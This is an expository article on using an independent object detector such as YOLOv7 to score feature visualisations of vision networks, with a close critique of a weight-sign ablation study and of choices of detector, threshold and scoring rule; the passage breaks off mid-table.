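# Scoring Feature Visualisations with an Independent Object Detector, and Whether the Score Is Valid

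## Feature visualisations, object detectors and the question the score answers

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer synthesises to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers make these images to learn how networks that recognise pictures work inside. Such a network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers (its weights), adds up the products and passes on one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right label for most photographs. It leaves no record of what the units in the earlier layers respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

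An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and assigns a number to each box. Running one on feature visualisations may indicate whether the images show objects. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (2026), in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, used a detector to compare visualisations made before and after removing a network's positive or negative weights. Few other published studies have used a detector in this way, so much of the argument for or against the method has to come from how feature visualisation and object detectors work.

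### Making the image

The older way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs don't show which part of the image caused the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. A synthesised image starts with neither, so anything in the final image is there because it raised the activation or because the synthesis procedure added it.

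Researchers also call the procedure activation maximisation. In its plainest form it goes like this:

1. Choose what to excite. This can be one neuron at one position in the image, a channel (the same unit repeated at every position), or the output unit for a class such as "bell pepper". *SALVE* (2025) extends the method to features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations.
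2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Work out, for every pixel, how a small change would alter the activation. This is the gradient. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and leave the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat until the activation reaches a set level or the steps run out.

With $x_t$ for the image at step $t$, $a(x)$ for the activation and $\epsilon$ for the step size, the third step is

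$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The procedure fails when run exactly as described. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier with 1,000 categories, they got an image that the network labels "bell pepper" but people see as fine-grained noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the noise to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. These layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but the researchers say they do not fully understand the effect.

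The usual remedy is a penalty for unnatural images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the objective in its current form:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big( a(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

Here $R(x)$ is large for images that look wrong in some specified way, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle, but also genuine edges.

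Other constraints do not appear in the formula. Olah and colleagues randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image by up to 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5 per cent before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The 2025 paper uses magnitude-constrained optimisation, which treats the image as a sum of waves, holds the strength of each wave fixed and changes only where its peaks fall.

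Every constraint on a feature visualisation influences the resulting image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints "may introduce external biases", and *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) raises the same concern about how faithfully the images show what drives a unit. Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in which weak constraints produce noise, while strong ones produce realistic images but risk misleading correlations. This problem also affects detector scores, because a constraint that makes images look natural may also make them look more like objects.

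### Searching over codes

An image generator is a particularly strong constraint. It is a network that turns a short code, a list of numbers, into an image, so that the search can run over codes and not over pixels. With $G(h)$ for the image that the generator makes from code $h$, the objective becomes

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( a(G(h)) - R(h) \big)$$

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from 4,096 activations in a late layer of CaffeNet. They passed the gradient of a neuron's activation back through the target network (the one under study) and then through the generator, and used it to adjust the generator's input. This method can only find images that the generator can produce, which tend to have natural colours and coherent shapes.

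Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights, and there is no such access to a brain, so Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, used a method that needs no gradient, called XDream. It starts with 20 random codes, which the generator turns into 20 images. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the codes whose images activate the target unit more strongly to produce the next 20. In one run on a CaffeNet output unit, they used 500 generations, or 10,000 images, and the activation levelled off at around generation 300. The best image of the last generation produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet.

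Some later work replaces the genetic algorithm with covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, ranks them by result, and uses the best to update the distribution's mean and covariance, as *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) explains. The next draws then concentrate in the directions where the activation has been rising.

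Searches of this sort need only one number per image, so they work equally on an artificial unit and on a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. In both cases, the generator's biases affect the images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran CMA-ES on the same recording sites with two generators: DeePSim, which tends to produce textures without whole objects, and BigGAN, which produces photorealistic, object-centred pictures and does not readily produce anything else. One of their BigGAN runs began with a well-formed, alpaca-like shape, before the neurons had guided the search. A detector would presumably have scored that first image well. Scores can vary more with a generator of the DeePSim type, because some of its codes yield images that resemble no particular object, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*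 notes.

There is evidence that visualisations made with a generator still reflect what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks partly on altered photographs: one on pictures cut into quarters and shuffled, one on pictures with swapped colour channels, and one on blurred pictures. They then visualised the units for the altered classes with their usual generator, which had been trained on normal photographs. The images showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, matching the alterations. The generator is therefore not the only source of structure in the images, but it may still be one, and the test does not measure how much it contributes.

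### What a detector puts out

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced the YOLO detector, whose output is a convenient model for the rest. It resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell proposes two boxes, which makes 98 per image. A box comes with five numbers: two for the position of its centre, one each for its width and height, and a confidence. The definition of confidence is

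$$\text{confidence} = \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IOU}$$

Intersection over union (IOU) is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. During training, the true boxes are available, and the network learns to output the IOU where there is an object and 0 where there is none. A new image has no true box, so the confidence is only the network's estimate of the IOU.

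Each cell also estimates, for each of the 20 classes in the training set, the probability that an object in the cell belongs to that class. Multiplying the two gives a class-specific confidence for every box:

$$\Pr(\text{Class}_i \mid \text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IOU} = \Pr(\text{Class}_i) \times \text{IOU}$$

In an invented example, a box with confidence 0.6 in a cell that gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 has a dog confidence of 0.3. The 0.6 is itself the product of two factors, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of some kind, which is objectness in the strict sense, and how well the box fits that object. It could come from a high probability of an object in a badly placed box or a lower probability in a well-placed one, and the product alone doesn't show which. This could matter for feature visualisations in particular. Nguyen and colleagues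 describe images for the bell pepper unit that contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. It is unclear what the true box would be in such an image, and the confidence might well drop even though the pieces are easy to see.

A threshold first discards boxes with low confidence. Then, when several boxes pick up the same object, non-maximal suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Researchers reduce the remaining boxes to one number per image, the image score, for instance by taking the highest confidence.

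### Why not simply look at the images

Most researchers who study feature visualisations judge the images by looking at them, which takes time. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of six networks trained on ImageNet, or 2,400 units in total. If a viewer spent five seconds (again an invented figure) on one image per unit, a single pass would take over three hours, and a study that removes weights needs another pass for every altered version of the network. Redmon and colleagues ran their detector at 45 images per second on 2015 hardware, so it would finish a pass in under a minute.

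Judging images by eye is also subjective. In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is to people, so people have to judge it subjectively. They also chose their search settings by which ones gave the best-looking images. Olah and colleagues label one group of their pictures "hand-picked for interpretability". Both teams are open about this selection, and it does little harm when the aim is to show what a technique can produce. But when the aim is to compare two conditions, an experimenter who picks good examples from one and typical examples from the other can create the difference that the study then reports. A detector applies the same rule to every image. Someone still has to choose the detector and the threshold, but others can inspect those choices.

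The score needs an independent detector because neither a neuron's activation nor the target network's own label reliably shows whether an image is recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image excites a neuron and how recognisable it is, and the target network gave a noise image the label "bell pepper". An independent detector is one that is trained separately from the target network and plays no part in making the images. This independence is limited, because Redmon and colleagues first trained most of their detector's layers on ImageNet, the same collection that many target networks and generators learn from.

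### Detection, recognition and encoding

People may cite a high score in support of any of three claims:

- Detection: the detector fires on the image, meaning that at least one box clears the threshold.
- Recognition: a person who looked at the image would recognise an object in it.
- Encoding: the target network encodes that object, meaning that the unit in question responds to it in ordinary photographs.

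The score establishes only detection. Researchers use it as a proxy for recognition, measuring it in place of the quantity they care about. It is even less direct evidence of encoding, because encoding concerns how the network handles photographs and the detector was run only on a synthetic image.

A detector can detect an object where a person would see only background. Redmon and colleagues report that Fast R-CNN, one of the best detectors of the time, mistakes patches of background for objects because it lacks the larger context. YOLO made less than half as many of these errors, but it still made some. Both detectors were tested on photographs, the kind of image they had trained on, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer false alarms on images that look stranger.

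Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built a case of recognition without encoding. They took a classifier with one unit that responds to feathers and another to donuts, and added a small circuit that ends in a new unit. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because a feature visualisation looks unlike a photograph at every stage from noise to finished picture. The new unit copies the feather unit for photographs and the donut unit for synthetic images. Its feature visualisation therefore shows a donut, which a viewer would recognise and a detector with a donut class might well find, even though the unit responds only to feathers in photographs. When they did the same to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

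Nobody expects to find that circuit in an ordinary network, but Wang and Ponce's experiment is closer to normal practice. The BigGAN search that began with the alpaca-like shape ended with a bird-like creature on grass, while the DeePSim search for the same site ended with a brown curved surface. The neurons fired about equally for both images, which Wang and Ponce attribute to shared local features, such as the curved edge that forms the bird's neck. If they are right, the site responds to a curve, and the bird is a product of the generator. A detector would probably have given the two images very different scores.

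A low score can also mislead. CaffeNet has an output unit for loudspeakers, and the ImageNet photograph that activates it most shows a loudspeaker. The image that Xiao and Kreiman evolved for this unit has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but shows no realistic object. A detector might find nothing in that image, even though the unit does respond to loudspeakers.

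## A study that used the method: removing positive and negative weights

An active input raises a unit's activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce tested whether the two kinds of weight carry different parts of a picture. They took networks trained on ImageNet, removed weights of one sign, made new feature visualisations and compared them with the originals. They concluded that positive weights emphasise objects and negative weights encode context, such as the texture of a background.

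The study's abstract reports these findings without settings or figures and does not mention a detector. A machine-written summary of the paper supplies many of the missing details, including the detector's name, but these are unconfirmed.

### The Dale index

The question comes from neuroscience. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* describes Dale's principle, which says that a neuron in the mammalian cortex either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. Excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by roughly 4 to 1. In an artificial network whose activations are never negative, the same rule requires each unit $j$ to be either excitatory, with $W_{ij} \ge 0$ for every $i$, or inhibitory, with $W_{ij} \le 0$ for every $i$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$.

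Ordinary image classifiers don't follow this rule. One unit may send a positive weight to the output for "bell pepper" and a negative weight to the output for "loudspeaker". Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly measured how close each channel comes to the rule with a quantity they call the Dale index:

$$D = \max(p_+, p_-)$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the proportions of the channel's outgoing weights that are positive and negative. For example, a channel with 700 positive and 300 negative weights has an index of 0.7. The index ranges from 0.5, for an even split, to 1, when all the weights have the same sign. Weights with random signs average slightly more than 0.5, about 0.51 for 1,000 weights, because a random split is rarely exactly even.

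The index is reportedly near 0.5 before training and rises as the network learns. It is also higher in later layers and in VGG networks (a family of image classifiers) that use batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. According to the abstract, networks with a higher Dale index in their output layer also tend to classify ImageNet photographs more accurately. These networks differ in design too, so the correlation doesn't show that consistent signs make a network more accurate.

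The Dale index counts weights regardless of their size. A channel with 90 tiny positive weights and 10 large negative ones scores 0.9 as a positive channel, although its main effect may be to inhibit. The index also covers the weights that leave a channel, whereas the main ablation experiment removes weights that enter an output unit. We can therefore infer little from a high Dale index about what a given output unit would lose in an ablation.

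### Removing weights by degrees

Setting every positive weight to zero at once would show only the extreme case, so Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly removed them by degrees. They took all the weights of one sign, sorted them from largest to smallest in absolute value, and set the largest to zero until they had removed a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the total. If $S$ is the set of weights of that sign, they removed the first $k$ weights, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

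$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |w_i|}{\sum_{w \in S} |w|} \ge \alpha$$

Suppose a unit has four positive weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 10. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the procedure removes only the 5. At $\alpha = 0.6$ it removes both the 5 and the 3, which is 80 per cent of the total rather than 60. Overshoot this large disappears when a unit has thousands of weights. Because $\alpha$ is a fraction of each sign's own total, the same value can remove a larger absolute amount from one sign than from the other.

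Most image classifiers pass their activations through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that activations after this step cannot be negative. The activation of an output unit for image $x$ is then

$$a(x) = b + \sum_{i \in P} w_i \, r_i(x) - \sum_{i \in N} |w_i| \, r_i(x)$$

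where $b$ is a constant, $r_i(x) \ge 0$ is the activation of input $i$, and $P$ and $N$ are the inputs with positive and negative weights. Taking a term out of the first sum can only lower $a(x)$ or leave it as it was, and taking one out of the second can only raise it or leave it. Reportedly, the search reached much lower activations after the removal of positive weights and slightly higher ones after the removal of negative weights. The formula guarantees the direction of both changes, so only their size is informative.

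The formula also shows why removing all the positive weights is a poor test. Without them, $a(x)$ can never exceed $b$, and the search can at best find an image that keeps the negatively weighted inputs at zero. Drawing the object, or anything else the positive weights had responded to, no longer raises the activation. Partial removal leaves some positive weights to counteract the negative ones, so intermediate values of $\alpha$ are more informative.

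Removing negative weights affects the visualisation less directly. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that common interpretability tools, including feature visualisation, rely on images that strongly excite a feature. Such images contain little of what the negative weights respond to, because it would lower the activation. Suppose the bell pepper unit has a negative weight from a channel that responds to grass. The original visualisation would tend to contain little grass, but after the ablation grass could appear without lowering the activation. On this reading, negative weights encode context that counts against the class.

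### Making the images

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly used DeePSim and BigGAN, the two image generators that Wang and Ponce used, and searched the generators' input codes with CMA-ES. They made 20 images for each unit in each ablation condition and covered 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for a total of 2,000 images per network and condition with one generator. The networks included AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, and versions trained to resist adversarial attacks.

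A gradient-based search would have been possible in the artificial networks, but a gradient-free search could be used in both the networks and the monkeys they were compared with.

The detector's score depends on the generator. BigGAN tends to generate whole objects, so its images might still score high after an ablation has removed the unit's preference for the object. Scores for DeePSim images could drop more. Whether the detector scored images from one generator or both is unconfirmed.

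### The detector

The detector was reportedly YOLOv7, a later member of the YOLO family. *YOLOv7* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports an average precision of 56.8 per cent, the highest of any detector then known that could process at least 30 images per second on the same type of processor. Average precision summarises how many of the true objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are wrong. More accurate detectors have appeared since, according to Ultralytics' *YOLOv7* documentation.

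The detector's training matters more for this study than its rank. Ultralytics states that YOLOv7 was trained from scratch using only MS COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes. If Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce used the standard version, their detector shared no training collection with the networks they were studying, so it was more independent than the original YOLO, which was trained partly on ImageNet. However, the detector, the target networks and the generators all learned from photographs.

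The name YOLOv7 covers several networks, including two listed in the supplement to *YOLOv7* as E6, with 97.2 million parameters, and D6, with 154.7 million. The average precision of these two differs by less than half a percentage point, but it was measured only on photographs, so they could react differently to synthetic images.

"Objectness" is ambiguous too. The supplement shows objectness maps, which give the network's estimate of whether an object is present at each position. A researcher could take the score directly from such a map or first multiply it by a class probability, as the original YOLO does. An image of a creature outside the known classes might score well by the first method and badly by the second.

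Several details of the scoring remain unconfirmed:

- the version of YOLOv7 and the output that supplied the score
- the threshold, if there was one, and the rule for reducing many boxes to one number
- the images that served as comparisons, beyond the visualisations made before ablation
- the statistical test behind the reported difference.

The missing test affects how far readers can rely on the word "significant". Twenty images of the same unit are not independent observations, because they all come from a search for the same target. A test that treated all 2,000 images as independent could find a small difference significant when a test on the 100 class averages would not.

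### What changed in the images

The objectness score reportedly fell significantly when positive weights were removed and stayed almost the same when negative weights were removed. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives a score for any value of $\alpha$, so the size of the drop is unclear. The abstract also says that images lose object-related structure without positive inputs, while mainly their background textures change without negative inputs.

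The other measures reportedly point the same way.

| Measure | Positive weights removed | Negative weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's objectness score | Significantly lower | Almost unchanged |
| Similarity to the original images | Falls sharply | Changes little |
| Spatial frequencies most affected | Low | High, in textures |
| Highest activation the search reached | Much lower | Slightly higher |

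To measure similarity, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly ran the images through a group of other networks and compared the resulting activations. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists of activations for two images, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no pattern in common. The reported figure is an average over pairs of images, with one image from before the ablation and one from after. With 20 images on each side, each unit has up to 400 such pairs.

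LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) also compares images through a network's activations, but it does so position by position, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It reportedly led to the same conclusion. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness and colour vary across an image, so broad shapes have low frequencies and fine textures have high ones. According to the abstract, removing positive inputs disrupts low-frequency structure, which is consistent with the loss of large shapes.

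Cosine similarity and LPIPS measure how much an image has changed, but not what it has lost. An image that changes a great deal will probably lose its object whichever weights were removed, and an image that hardly changes will keep it. The reported pattern could therefore mean that positive weights encode objects, or only that removing them changes the whole image more. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly found about as many positive as negative weights per unit and took this as evidence that positive and negative weights encode different things, but equal numbers of weights don't imply equal effects on the image.

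A fairer comparison would match the two conditions on how much the images have changed. Suppose that removing 30 per cent of the positive weights lowered the cosine similarity as much as removing 90 per cent of the negative weights (invented figures). A lower objectness score after removing the positive weights would then be evidence that positive weights matter specially for objects. This comparison is possible only if removing negative weights can change the images enough to match the change from removing positive weights.

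### Other networks and other layers

The abstract reports that the separation between positive and negative weights is more pronounced in adversarially robust models, which are networks trained on photographs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Removing negative weights from a robust ResNet-50 reportedly often turned the background white. This is a clear sign that those weights had affected the background, but a white background could also change the detector's score for an object even if the object itself is unchanged.

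Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also reportedly compared robustness with the change in cosine similarity after ablation. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the rank correlation was −0.51 for positive weights ($p = 9 \times 10^{-6}$) and −0.52 for negative weights ($p = 6 \times 10^{-6}$), meaning that the images of more robust networks changed more. Since the two correlations are almost equal, they show that robust networks are more sensitive to losing weights of either sign. They are not evidence of a wider gap between the signs, so the claim of a stronger separation needs support from other results, such as the white backgrounds.

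The effect also persists in networks that learn without labels. The summary's example is SimSiam, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Objects reportedly disappeared from its visualisations at lower levels of ablation, and the separation was slightly weaker. The earlier layers can therefore develop features that divide in this way without object category labels.

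The separation vanishes with non-rectified activations. The reported example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which can output negative as well as positive numbers. A negative input with a positive weight then lowers the unit's activation. A tanh network also has a symmetry that a rectified network lacks. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of everything that enters a unit and of every weight that leaves it doesn't change the network's outputs. The sign of a weight is therefore arbitrary, so positive and negative weights should not differ consistently.

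In intermediate layers, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce used the Dale index to choose channels. The channels with the most consistently positive outgoing weights encoded localised features that resembled objects, and those with the most consistently negative weights encoded dispersed background features. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the positive channels reportedly showed fragments such as snouts and eyes, and the negative ones showed sky or grass. In the first layer, positive channels reportedly responded to fine, colourless edges, and negative ones to broad patches of colour. Positive weights are therefore linked to low frequencies at the output but to high frequencies in the first layer.

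Weight signs are also harder to interpret in the middle of a network. A positive weight may feed into a unit that inhibits the output, in which case the weight works against the class. For these layers, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly extended the ablation by using gradients to estimate each connection's contribution to the output.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* studied contributions of this kind in ResNet-50. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation weakened progressively in later layers. This agrees only loosely with the reported rise of the Dale index with depth, because the sign of a contribution describes its net effect on the output and can differ from the sign of the weight.

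### The monkey recordings

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also made feature visualisations for neurons in three areas of the monkey visual cortex: V1, the first cortical area to process visual input; V4, a later area; and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to complex shapes and objects. They fitted linear models that predict a neuron's firing from the network layer that feeds the classification units. The models reproduced features similar to those the neurons preferred, and removing the models' positive inputs changed these features more than removing their negative inputs did.

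These ablations changed only the models, not the monkeys' synapses. The monkeys reportedly then saw images made with the altered models, and their neurons fired less for images made without positive weights. Across 59 models, removing negative weights had little effect on firing. However, models with only positive weights predicted firing less accurately, which suggests that the negative weights carried useful information.

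The signs of the weights in these models are less certain than those in a trained classifier. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly fitted 4,096 weights to the responses to only 160 images. Many sets of weights would fit so few images equally well, and the fitting method, partial least squares, arrives at one of them by combining the inputs into a few summary variables. The sign of a single weight may therefore depend on the method as well as on the neuron.

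In another experiment, which did not depend on ablating a model, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, and the neuron responded more strongly. They suggest that clearing the background probably reduced the inhibition it caused. The feature also stands out more on a cleared background, which could explain the stronger response, so the result is consistent with their account but does not confirm it.

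### The limits the study states

Most of the conclusions concern output units, and the tests reportedly covered only 100 classes per network because of the computation required. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce expect larger simulations to agree with their results, and say that using more than 160 images might improve the models of neurons. They do not equate positive and negative weights with excitatory and inhibitory neurons, since that would require a network that strictly follows Dale's principle. They also leave open where the boundary between positive and negative weights lies, and whether it divides foreground from background or shape from texture. Scores from a detector that finds only objects cannot settle that last question, because removing a shape could lower them as much as removing a foreground object.

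## Choosing a detector and reducing its output to one number

A detector produces hundreds or thousands of boxes per image. To reduce these to one score, researchers must choose a type of detector, a class list, an input size, a threshold and a rule for combining the boxes. Any of these choices can change which of two images scores higher. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce reportedly used YOLOv7's objectness score, which many newer detectors don't have.

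### Which detectors have an objectness output

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, needed a description of detector output that would fit almost any model. They wrote each proposed box $i$ as

$$d_i = [L_i, \; O_i, \; P_i]$$

where $L_i$ is the position of the box, $O_i$ is its objectness, between 0 and 1, and $P_i$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The middle term is optional. They used it for YOLOv3 and left it out for another detector, Faster R-CNN, which does not return one.

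YOLOv3 trained on COCO gives 85 numbers per box: four for position, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, trained the objectness output towards 1 for the predefined box shape that overlaps a labelled object most, and towards 0 for shapes that match nothing. YOLOv7 also has a separate objectness output, but in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmyolo.models.dense_heads.yolov7_head*, part of an open-source library that reimplements YOLO detectors, its target is the IOU between the predicted box and the labelled one. YOLOv7's score therefore also depends on how well the box fits, as the original YOLO's confidence does, so it is not on the same scale as YOLOv3's.

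YOLOv8 dropped objectness. According to OpenMMLab's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8*, its designers removed both the objectness output and the related part of the training, leaving 80 class scores and four coordinates per box. However, *Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of YOLOv12, YOLO11, YOLOv10, YOLOv9 and YOLOv8* (2024) lists objectness among the tasks that YOLOv8's final layers handle. The documentation from Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv8, lists only layers for box positions and classes, which supports OpenMMLab's account. It also describes these layers as compatible with v3 and v5 models, so a "YOLOv3" loaded through the current library may have no objectness either. A quick way to check is to count the decoded numbers per box, which for COCO's 80 classes is 85 with objectness and 84 without.

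If a detector has no objectness output, the nearest substitute is a box's highest class score. This measures how much the box looks like one of the 80 classes, which is narrower than whether it contains any object. YOLOv3's class scores can't be used without its objectness score. Redmon and Farhadi trained them only on boxes matched to an object, so nothing in the training keeps them low on empty background.

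DETR, a transformer-based detector from 2020, offers another substitute. It has a fixed number of "queries", each of which outputs one box and a set of class probabilities that add up to 1. One class is "no object", so 1 minus its probability serves as an objectness score. Some later query-based detectors score each class independently and have no such class. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, report that the larger versions of YOLO27, released in 2026, also use queries, so the newest YOLO models need to be checked for a "no object" class too.

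Faster R-CNN computes something like objectness, but only internally. Its first stage, the region proposal network, scores candidate regions as object or background and passes the best ones to a second stage, which assigns classes. A researcher can read out the first-stage score with some extra code.

| Detector | Separate objectness output | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Yes, trained towards 1 for a matched box | Not needed |
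| YOLOv7 | Yes, trained towards the IOU | Not needed |
| YOLOv8 | No | Highest class score |
| DETR | No | 1 minus the "no object" probability |
| Faster R-CNN | Not in the final output | Score from the region proposal network |

A newer detector isn't necessarily better. OpenMMLab notes that the gains of recent YOLO models come from COCO, and that researchers have not extensively tested how well those gains carry over to other datasets. For feature visualisations, a documented objectness output may matter more than a few points of average precision on photographs.

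### The class list

Most ready-made detectors are trained on the 80 classes of COCO, while most target networks in this kind of research are trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, all of which fall under COCO's single class "dog", so if an ablation changed a visualisation from a beagle to a poodle, the detector's confidence in "dog" might not change. Many other ImageNet classes, including goldfish, bell pepper and loudspeaker, have no counterpart in COCO.

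Objectness doesn't depend on naming the object, but it may not avoid the problem, because the detector learned what counts as an object from the same labels. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) describes how YOLOv3 is trained to predict "no object" at every position without a labelled object. A goldfish in a COCO photograph has no label, so the detector learns to treat it as background. It may still detect an object in a synthetic goldfish image if the goldfish resembles a bird.

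COCO has no goldfish class, so a detector trained on it may score a goldfish visualisation close to zero before any weights are removed. The score then can't fall much, however badly the ablation damages the visualisation. Averaging over many such classes would make the ablation's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by reporting the classes with a COCO counterpart separately from the rest.

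A longer class list helps. Sapkota and Karkee mention YOLO9000, an early detector that covered about 9,000 categories, but it learned most of them from ImageNet labels, which makes it less independent.

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as OWL-ViT and Grounding DINO, accept the class name as text and return the regions of the image that match it. A researcher can type "goldfish" and get a score without retraining the detector. But the score depends on the wording, so "goldfish" may score differently from "a photo of a goldfish" or "fish". Naming only the expected object also makes a match more likely, because the detector has no other label to give an orange blob. The researcher should use one prompt template for all classes and supply the same list of alternative labels with every image.

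### Input size and resizing

Detectors work at a fixed input size or a small range of sizes. The default in OpenMMLab's *mmyolo.datasets* is 640 pixels. A visualisation 256 pixels wide has to be enlarged two and a half times or padded to reach that size. Enlarging blurs fine texture and makes the object bigger, while padding keeps the object small and adds an artificial border.

Even on photographs, YOLOv3's average precision rose from 28.2 per cent with 320-pixel inputs to 33.0 per cent with 608-pixel inputs. Redmon and Farhadi also found it comparatively weak on medium and large objects, which is a drawback for scoring feature visualisations in which a single object fills the frame.

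The number of boxes depends on the input size too. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, counted them for YOLOv4, which divides a 416-pixel image into three grids and proposes three boxes per cell:

$$3 \times (13^2 + 26^2 + 52^2) = 10{,}647$$

At 640 pixels the grids have 20, 40 and 80 cells per side, and the same design produces 25,200 boxes. Any rule that adds up boxes will tend to give higher scores at the larger size.

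An object's position in the image also affects its score. When Limberg and colleagues shifted an image by a few pixels, the confidence moved from one grid cell to its neighbour. An object near the border between two cells might therefore score slightly differently after a shift too small for a viewer to notice. Averaging the score over several small shifts would reduce this noise with little extra computation.

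### The threshold

Besides applying a confidence threshold and non-maximal suppression, a detector usually limits how many boxes it returns. The settings for all three steps are easy to overlook because the software supplies defaults. For example, an export command in Ultralytics' *YOLOv7* documentation writes a limit of 100 boxes and an overlap threshold of 0.65 into the exported model.

A confidence threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning across detectors. Redmon and Farhadi point out that average precision depends only on the rank order of the boxes within each class, not on the size of their scores. Suppose one detector gives three boxes scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives the same boxes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The two have the same average precision, but at a threshold of 0.6 the first keeps two boxes and the second keeps none. Scores may also differ in meaning between classes of a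 single detector, so a dog at 0.5 and a bird at 0.5 may not be equally certain.

When scoring visualisations, it is safer to set the detector's own threshold close to zero, save all the boxes and apply any cut-off later. A high threshold discards weak detections, so a faint object scores zero, the same as no object.

### Four scoring rules

Let image $x$ have boxes $i = 1, \dots, n$ with objectness $o_i$, and let $p_i(c)$ be the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains class $c$, given that it contains an object. The simplest rule takes the highest objectness:

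$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_i \; o_i$$

A second rule adds up all the boxes:

$$S_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

The third describes a set of $m$ images rather than one. It is the share whose highest objectness reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$F_\tau = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\max}(x) \ge \tau}{m}$$

The last rule uses the class $c^*$ that the target unit stands for:

$$S_{\text{target}}(x) = \max_i \; o_i \, p_i(c^*)$$

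Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues multiplied objectness, class and a measure of box overlap together, then took the maximum over boxes. They chose multiplication because, like a logical "and", it gives a low score if any factor is low.

Three invented images show how far the rules can disagree. Image A, made for a unit that represents a dog breed, has one box with objectness 0.82 and a dog confidence of 0.60. Image B has five boxes with objectness 0.30 each. Image C, made for a goldfish unit, has one box, which the detector labels "bird", with objectness 0.55.

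| Image | Highest objectness | Sum over boxes | Reaches 0.5? | Target-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
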